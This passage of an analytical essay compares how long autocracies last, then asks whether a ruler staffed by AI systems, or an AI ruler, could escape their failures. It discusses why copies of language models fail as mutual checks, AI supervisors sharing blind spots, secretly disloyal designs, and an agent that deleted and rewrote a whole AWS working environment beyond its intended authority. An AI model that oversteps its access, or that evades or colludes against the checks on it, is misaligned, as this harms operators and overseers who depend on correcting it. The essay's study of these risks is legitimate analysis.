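Some researchers have tried to measure how widely past societies shared power. In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies*, Peregrine (2018) studied 33 societies that experienced 22 severe disasters. He tested whether societies cope better when more people take part in decisions, and whether they do so when they enforce strict social norms.

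Jehn (2023), in *Participation, inclusion, democracy, and resilience*, explains that Peregrine used archaeological evidence to score ancient societies on participation and strictness. He scored participation by measures such as leaders' privileges, how far they shared authority and how many foreign contacts the society had. Strictness was harder to judge, so he used indirect signs, such as how standardised people's houses and pottery were. He then compared these scores with changes in population, health, nutrition and conflict after each disaster.

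Societies with more participation suffered less, and strictness made no clear difference. Peregrine later found a similar pattern in 20 societies that lived through the cold years after a series of volcanic eruptions began in 536. The correlation between exclusive leadership and social disruption was about 0.47, so leadership accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in disruption.

This is some of the more direct evidence that concentrated power makes societies fragile, but the samples are small and the scores combine several things. For example, a society with many foreign contacts might survive a famine by importing grain, whoever makes its decisions. Peregrine also didn't measure whether exclusive leaders were more likely to lose power.

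Jehn describes a similar result from modern countries. Thung-Hong Lin compared 150 countries over the years 1995 to 2009 and found that natural disasters affected fewer people in more democratic countries and where governments spent a larger share of national income. Jehn argues that a democratic government has more reason to protect everyone, but also needs the money and staff to do it.

### Good government and severe collapse

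In *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (2020), Blanton, Feinman and colleagues scored 30 premodern states on the public goods they provided, how well their administrations handled complaints and controlled officials, and the limits on their leaders' power. States that depended on their people's taxes and labour scored much higher than those whose rulers had their own sources of wealth, as Drago and Laine's argument about oil states would predict.

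| | More authoritarian states | Better-governed states |
|---|---|---|
| Average time the system lasted | 152 years | 166 years |
| Tax revolts, factional violence and succession crises | More frequent | Less frequent |
| Usual severity of collapse | Minor | Major |

In a statement from the Field Museum (2020), Feinman says that well-governed states may have lasted slightly longer, but the 14-year difference is not statistically significant. The study covered only 30 states, so it could have missed a large difference. If these states' lifespans varied as much as those of Ciliberti's empires, chance could easily shift the difference by 100 years in either direction.

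Better-governed and authoritarian states differed somewhat more clearly in how badly they collapsed. Blanton and colleagues call a collapse major if the whole political system fell apart and population, trade and farming declined sharply. Most of the better-governed states had major collapses, while most of the authoritarian ones had only minor declines. The comparison covers just 19 states, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25.

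Their explanation is that good governments had built roads, opened up cities and encouraged trade, so distant places came to depend on one another. When the state failed, these connections failed too. People whose rulers had never built such connections had less to lose. If this is right, the benefits of good government can make a society more vulnerable when that government fails, just as dependence between two networks can turn a partial failure into a complete one.

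But a state could count as well governed in this study without sharing power widely. Three of the four that Blanton and colleagues examine closely had emperors: Rome, Ming China and Mughal India. They argue that in each, early rulers earned people's trust and later ones squandered it. Marcus Aurelius's son Commodus preferred fighting as a gladiator to governing, and rivals fought over the empire for generations after his murder. The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb abandoned his predecessors' religious tolerance and taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims. Both cases fit the view that depending on one person is dangerous, even when the rest of the state is well designed.

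The fourth state, Venice, could impeach its doge, the head of government, and kept up its standards for much longer. But in the 1620s its ruling council failed to punish a doge whose family had plainly broken the rules.

Blanton and colleagues probably blame individual rulers too much. By their own account, Ming emperors began neglecting their duties not long after 1400, but the dynasty lasted until 1644. Venice survived for more than 170 years after the scandal over the doge. Over such long periods, it is hard to separate the effects of rulers' failings from those of everything else that happened, such as the shift of trade from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic.

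### Personal, military and party rule

Modern autocracies offer a better comparison, because researchers know more about who holds power in them. Geddes and colleagues classify them partly by whether one person, the armed forces or a party is in control. In an earlier study, *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), Barbara Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personalist ones about 15 and single-party ones about 23. Many single-party regimes were still in power at the time, so their eventual average would be higher.

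Regimes controlled by a party outlast those controlled by one man, which fits the view that concentration shortens a regime's life. But military regimes, in which a group of officers often shares power, end soonest. A likely reason is that officers can return to their barracks and keep their careers, so they may prefer handing over power to letting a crisis split the army. A personalist ruler usually has nowhere safe to go and more reason to fight on. What happens to rulers after they step down may affect how long a regime lasts as much as how much power they hold.

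A party or a well-organised inner circle can also replace a leader quickly. Geddes and colleagues give the example of Egypt, where Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in the hope of ending his secular regime. Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the regime continued under the same basic rules.

Attempts to concentrate power often fail before they reach this stage. Marina Nord and colleagues at the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy worldwide, studied periods since 1900 in which countries became markedly less democratic. Their paper *When autocratization is reversed* (2025) found that 52% of these declines led fairly directly to a recovery, as did 73% of those in the last 30 years. About 90% of the recoveries restored democracy to at least its earlier level, so roughly 47% of all the declines were fully reversed.

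These figures are encouraging for anyone trying to stop a leader who has begun to weaken the courts or the press. They are much less informative about a leader who has already disabled those institutions, because many of the reversals happened while judges, voters or opposition parties could still resist. A ruler who wants to last will try to remove that ability from all of them.

### How people fared afterwards

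An autocracy that ends may give way to democracy, another autocracy, foreign occupation, provisional government or rule by warlords. These are among the outcomes recorded by Geddes and colleagues, according to QoG, a data service at the University of Gothenburg.

Even rule by warlords may be better than the regime it replaces. Kemp argues that Somalis were better off after their dictatorship fell in 1991, although rival militias then fought for control. Whether they were better off probably depends on the years compared, because famine and civil war killed a great many people in the first two years after the fall. It may also depend on the region, since Somaliland, in the north, soon built a fairly stable government of its own.

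People have most to gain from a collapse when the state takes a lot and gives little back. Curry quotes an estimate that inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the maximum possible, where one person would own everything beyond what people need to survive. A peasant who stopped paying Rome's taxes might eat better if no local lord began to collect them instead. But a townsman who relied on imported grain, or on soldiers to keep the roads safe, could lose his livelihood.

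Skeletons sometimes show evidence of such losses. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* uses graves in one Greek city to estimate how long people lived. A 20-year-old could expect to live about 21 more years in the late Byzantine period, but fewer than 13 after Byzantine rule. Ottoman forces captured the city in 1430 after a long struggle. Graves from one city may not represent its whole population, let alone an empire's, and the estimate can't separate the effects of conquest from those of disease.

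### Reunified China and divided Europe

Concentrated power has returned in some places much more readily than in others. After the Han dynasty fell in 220, China was divided for most of the next 370 years, until the Sui dynasty reunified it in 589. Later dynasties also broke up, but the Song, the Mongols, the Ming and the Qing each brought most of the country back under one government. In western Europe, nobody rebuilt an empire on the scale of Rome's, although Charlemagne and Napoleon came closer than most.

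In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that geography helped to keep Europe divided, since mountains and seas separate its main centres of population, while northern China has a large open plain. China also lay next to the steppe, and the constant threat from mounted nomads there gave people reason to support large armies. Institutions mattered too, because after Rome fell, kings in western Europe largely lost the ability to tax, and powerful nobles, towns and bishops could resist them. Chinese rulers kept or soon restored a tax system and an administration that a conqueror could take over.

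In China, the administration that survived made it easier to concentrate power again, because a usurper who captured a working tax office only had to replace the people at the top. In Europe, more of the administration was lost, so an ambitious king had to rebuild it before he could use it. Concentrated power may therefore fail to return only when a collapse destroys much of what people rely on.

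Europe's division didn't end hierarchy. Most Europeans still lived under kings and lords, who could be as harsh as any emperor. Scheidel thinks the division eventually benefited ordinary people, because new ideas suppressed in one state could survive in a rival state, and this helped make modern economic growth possible. That benefit took more than a thousand years to arrive, and the states fought one another almost continually in the meantime.

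### One state above the rest

Because of Europe's history, many people expect states to combine against any state that grows too strong. If this balancing were reliable, an attempt to rule the world would provoke the alliance that defeats it. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues tested the idea on eight groups of states outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years.

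They found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In several regions, one state came to dominate the others and sometimes conquered them all. Threatened states often failed to unite because each hoped others would do the fighting, or because they recognised the danger too late. A conqueror was more likely to keep the places he took if he could govern them and use their resources for the next war.

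In ancient China, the state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BCE. Together they might have stopped it, but their alliances kept breaking down. Qin's harsh rule then provoked revolts that destroyed the dynasty within about 15 years. By 202 BCE the Han had reunited most of the empire, and they kept much of Qin's system of government. Qin's rulers undermined themselves, but the concentrated power they had created outlived them by centuries.

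Wohlforth and colleagues also found that dominant states often lost their position because new powers entered from outside the region. Outsiders played a large part in the endings Blanton and colleagues describe, too. The Manchus conquered Ming China, the English East India Company moved into the weakened Mughal Empire, and Venice surrendered to Napoleon.

No past regime has ruled the whole world, so each could face such rivals from outside. If conquest accounts for 70% of a 1 in 300 yearly risk of a regime ending, as in the simulation of Old World states, a global regime that escaped conquest would last 1,000 years on average instead of 300. To last much longer than that, its ruler would also have to remove nearly all of the internal causes, and no large state is known to have done so.

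## Whether a ruler served by AI systems could avoid these failures

Most of the internal dangers to past rulers came from people, such as generals who deserted, officials who lied and heirs who changed course. Finnveden and colleagues argue that loyal AI staff could remove these dangers, and many of their safeguards depend on copies of an AI system checking one another's work. Copies can easily catch each other's random mistakes but are much worse at catching mistakes they all make. Recent tests of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, suggest that such shared mistakes are common.

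### Votes among copies

If an AI official decides wrongly 10% of the time, a majority vote among three copies would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, provided their errors are independent. Majority voting among copies protects a stored mind from faulty digits in the same way.

Sometimes, though, a misleading report or a gap in their training may lead all the copies to the same answer. If this happens in 30% of cases, and the shared answer is wrong 10% of the time, the majority errs in 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2.8%, or about 5%, of all cases. Adding copies reduces only the second term.

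| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one shared answer in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.1% |
| Any larger number | approaches zero | never below 3% |

Models may also share errors to some degree on every question, rather than completely on some and not at all on others. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that voting still has a limit in that case. Whether a model errs there depends partly on its own luck and partly on something that affects every model, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common part. If each model has an error rate of e, the majority's error rate can't fall below

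Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is less than x. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 1% if ρ is 0.3, 3.5% if it is 0.5, and 8.8% if it is 0.9.

An error rate of 3% would be excellent for tax appeals but dangerous for decisions on which the ruler's survival depends. Even if he faced just one such decision a century, and fell whenever he got it wrong, his yearly risk of falling would rise by about 1 in 3,300. He could then expect to last a few thousand years, not the millions that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind.

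### What language models get wrong together

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 freely available models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model typically reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single copy. If the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79%.

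The copies differed at random, but about 91% of the variation in their errors came from the question, since all copies of a model tended to miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. If ρ is that shared fraction, N copies are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1. Taking every answer from a different model raised this only to about 1.65.

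Debate didn't help much either. The copies first answered alone, then saw each other's answers and revised their own in two further rounds. By the end, the spread of answers had shrunk by 93%, but the shared error was almost unchanged. An observer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident without good reason. This counts against a safeguard proposed by Finnveden and colleagues, in which fresh copies argue about important decisions. Finnveden and colleagues would also brief each copy differently. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that varying the instructions helped a little, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant once they corrected for the number of things they had tried.

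The models in that study were small, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. This was true across more than 350 models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

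This matters for supervision as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated less accurate models because it marked answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. An AI supervisor might likewise approve an official's bad plan because it would have made the same mistake.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest then available. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have been right more than 94.8% of the time. A standard statistical model that used only the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on about 2% of problems. The study is a preprint by one author at a company. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and newer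 models may solve some of them.

Chen's warning about pairs follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on those 17 problems. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of them, as independent models would be. All three might never be wrong together, or they might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions. A ruler who compared his systems two at a time couldn't tell which was true.

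A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a ruler who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which model to trust. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that interpret images had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

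Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the official answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this and flagged 5.5% of their questions, but removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%. A better reason for caution is that today's developers train on much the same text and mostly aim for accuracy rather than trying to make their systems differ from competitors'. The results show that adding more copies or brands isn't enough to make systems independent, but leave open whether developers could design them to be.

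### Systems that differ on purpose

A controller could have separate teams build systems with different data and designs. If five systems each err 15% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 2.7% of the time. That is a lower error rate than any number of the copies in the table can reach, even though each copy is more accurate than each of the five systems. Results from existing models offer modest support for this approach. Chen found that a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model when the two were of similar quality. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% smaller than in teams of copies, but no mixture beat the best single model.

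Separate systems can also stop one error from becoming fatal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank because the iceberg opened five. If the power grid, the army and the food supply each have their own AI system, a ruler may survive the failure of any one, but a single flaw can disable all three if they run on the same model.

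But different systems are less likely to have exactly the same goal. Wei Dai's argument for very large AI organisations was that copies with a single goal have no reason to cheat each other, but five teams will probably turn the ruler's wishes into five slightly different goals. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of being secretly disloyal. With one design, the ruler has a 1% chance that his whole staff is disloyal. With five, that chance falls to 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one design is disloyal rises to about 5%.

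Which of these is safer depends on how much harm one disloyal system could do alone. The ruler could require three of the five to approve any use of force, which would cut the chance of a disloyal majority to about 1 in 100,000. But in an emergency, he would have to wait for three different systems to agree.

Finnveden and colleagues lean towards having one central source interpret an institution's complicated goal, with everyone else deferring to it. If officials each held their own interpretation, those interpretations might diverge and bring the officials into conflict. They recognise that this creates a single point of failure, and suggest having several interpreters who settle their differences before anyone acts. The debate experiment shows how this could go wrong, since interpreters may agree without getting any closer to the truth.

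Checks between systems also work only if the systems do what their owners intend, which nobody can yet guarantee. Chin and colleagues describe how Kiro, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, deleted and rewrote a whole working environment at AWS in December 2025, which it had the authority to do only by mistake. This caused an outage of more than 13 hours.

Failures in today's AI systems are weak evidence about mature ones. Developers now compete to release new models quickly, whereas an institution without rivals could spend decades testing one design. But a few years without incidents wouldn't show that anyone had eliminated the rare failures that matter over a million years.

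### One adviser for a whole society

Adopting a shared model everywhere can make decisions worse, even if the model is better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this with two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available.

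In a simple version, both firms want the one outstanding engineer among a hundred applicants. Recruiters identify her 60% of the time and the algorithm 80%. A recruiter or algorithm that fails to identify her ranks her last.

| | A firm's chance of hiring her with the algorithm | With its own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| The other firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 36% |
| The other firm uses recruiters | 56% | 42% |

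Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring her. The shared algorithm does harm even when nothing unusual happens, since each firm would have had a 42% chance if both had kept their recruiters. One firm's recruiters often notice someone the other's have missed.

How much harm algorithmic monoculture does is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The harm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model arises because each firm chooses for itself. A single ruler who saw the need could avoid it by ordering his ministries to use different methods, which is a point in favour of central control.

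Variety also matters when a new problem appears. Suppose a crop disease breaks out, and each possible response has a 10% chance of working. If 20 provinces each try something different, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and the rest can copy it. If they all adopt one model's first choice, and that choice is four times as likely to work, the chance is only 40%. The ruler could instead ask the model for 20 different ideas and have each province test one. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites a finding that, on creative tasks, models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do, so the 20 ideas might not be very different.

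People may also lose the ability to come up with their own responses. Chin and colleagues, who apply Ashby's law of requisite variety to AI, describe trials in which an AI assistant helped people solve problems until the researchers withdrew it without warning. These people then solved 57% of the test problems on fractions, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. If officials, doctors and farmers all came to rely on a few similar models, a whole society could lose responses in this way, and would notice only when the models failed.

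Chin and colleagues don't think this has to happen. Few people can now light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made almost everyone better at lighting fires. People who use AI can gain new abilities too. A ruler has less reason than a free society to encourage these abilities, because people who can manage without his AI systems no longer depend on him.

### Whether resets can stop decay

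The economist Robin Hanson argues that large organisations tend to decay from within, and that a world government would too. Complex systems, such as old software and old companies, adapt to particular circumstances, and each adaptation makes the next one harder. An economy can stay healthy while its companies decay because younger companies replace them, but nothing would be ready to replace a world government. The evidence that premodern states became more vulnerable over their first two centuries fits this argument, although it also fits several others.

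Finnveden and colleagues propose regularly resetting AI staff to a state that the institution has already tested. This deals well with one kind of decay, because a reset official has none of the friends to protect, favours to return or outdated habits that a human official may build up over thirty years in the same ministry.

A government's rules and machinery can decay as well as its staff. Suppose any two of its procedures have a 1 in 1,000 chance of conflicting. With 1,000 procedures, there are about 500,000 pairs and so about 500 conflicts. With 2,000 procedures, there are about 2,000 conflicts, because doubling the number of procedures quadruples the number of pairs. An AI official that had been reset would still face all of these conflicts, and would have forgotten how its predecessor got round them.

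The institution could also reset its rules, but the old rules may not suit the present, since a rulebook from year 1 would not cover the power stations of year 300. Designing a new rulebook from scratch would be better, and AI staff could have an advantage in doing this. Human governments rarely rebuild themselves, partly because the people who benefit from the old arrangements resist. AI staff might have no such stake, and could do centuries' worth of redrafting in a short time.

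Someone would still have to notice that the government needed rebuilding, and there would be no better-run country to compare it with. A world government could run two administrations side by side and compare the results, though the ruler would then be creating a possible rival to himself. The lack of competitors also protects a world government, since nobody outside it could overthrow it even if it decayed badly. Hanson's argument therefore gives good reason to expect such a government to get worse at its work, but weaker reason to expect it to fall, unless it decays so far that it can no longer cope with an accident or a revolt.

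### Stability and adaptation

An institution can protect its goals by limiting what its staff learn, but this also makes them less able to deal with new dangers. Chin and colleagues warn more generally that enforcing near-perfect agreement with a goal can take away the adaptability a system needs when its surroundings change.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on those surroundings. Suppose each update to the staff's knowledge has a 1 in 100,000 chance of corrupting their goals. Being out of date is also dangerous, and adds a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 if the institution updates once a year, half that if it updates twice, and so on. With u updates a year, the total yearly risk is

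u / 100,000 + 1 / (1,000u).

The total risk is lowest at ten updates a year, when it is 1 in 5,000. In a world so quiet that updating once a year leaves a risk of only 1 in 10 million from being out of date, the institution should update once a decade, and its total risk is 1 in 500,000. To become that safe in the more dangerous world, it would have to make each update 10,000 times less likely to corrupt its goals.

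A state with rivals can't choose to stop developing new technology, because its rivals will go on inventing weapons. A world government might be able to, especially if it also stopped its subjects from inventing things. Finnveden and colleagues add that stagnation would make testing easier, because an institution that never improved its AI systems would never have to test a system cleverer than its evaluators. They also expect few accidental computer viruses, because diseases evolve through copying errors, and error correction can remove almost all of those from software.

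The institution could avoid arguments or information that unsettle its staff. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best, and then train simple AI systems to recognise such material and keep it away from everyone else. This works only if the institution knows which options are safe. If a slow change in the climate or soil were making its usual policy fatal, the cautious choice might be the wrong one, and the filter might block the report that explained why.

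An institution that banned only philosophy would lose less than one that banned all new ideas, but philosophy is hard to separate from other new ideas. For example, a way to merge two AI minds would be a technical advance, but the institution couldn't decide whether to use it without asking whether the merged mind would still have the original goal. An institution that enforced the ban strictly would probably have to give up many useful technologies too.

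Stagnation therefore does most for a ruler's long-term survival when there are no rivals, reserves are large and surroundings change slowly. It would suit a ruler who cares only about staying in power on Earth. A ruler with larger ambitions, such as settling other solar systems, would have to accept more learning and more risk.

### A human ruler and an AI ruler

The remaining weaknesses depend on whether AI systems serve a human ruler or one of them rules.

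| Weakness | A human ruler with AI staff | An AI system that rules |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Remains unless medicine stops ageing | Mostly gone, since copies can carry on |
| Changes of goal | He may change his mind, or his advisers may change it for him | Learning may shift its goals, with nobody above it to notice |
| Disloyal enforcers | Anyone who can alter the software might take over | Copies may turn on each other if their goals diverge |
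| Shared errors | He may catch some, but can review very few decisions | It may have the same blind spots as its staff |
| Frightened subjects | They may hide the truth from him | They may hide the truth from it |

A human ruler may catch errors that his AI staff miss, because his mistakes probably differ from theirs. But he can check only a small share of their decisions. If his systems make a million decisions a day and he reviews 50, he sees 0.005% of them, and the systems select which ones he sees. He may also stop checking. Chin and colleagues describe an American general who consulted ChatGPT about leadership decisions in 2025, and point out that people often defer to flawed AI advice, especially when short of time.

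A ruler might try to escape death by having a computer run copies of his brain, but this could bring back the problem of rivals. Finnveden and colleagues observe that people's goals are partly about themselves. Each copy would want its own comfort and status, so a hundred copies of a dictator might get along no better than a hundred princes. Copies of an AI system whose goal concerned only the state of the world would avoid this problem, because their goal wouldn't depend on which copy held office.

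An AI ruler would also have no heir to fear, no need for sleep and no family that others could bribe. Its greatest remaining weakness may be that its staff are too similar to it. When a human dictator goes mad, his generals may notice and remove him. If an AI ruler's goals or beliefs went wrong for a reason that affected every copy, its generals would go wrong in the same way and see nothing to correct. That would make a coup less likely, but it would also leave nothing inside the government to stop the ruler from destroying itself by mistake.

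A human ruler could end up in the same position while keeping his title. If he came to approve whatever his AI advisers recommended, his government would have the blind spots of an AI ruler, and he would still be mortal and face a disputed succession.
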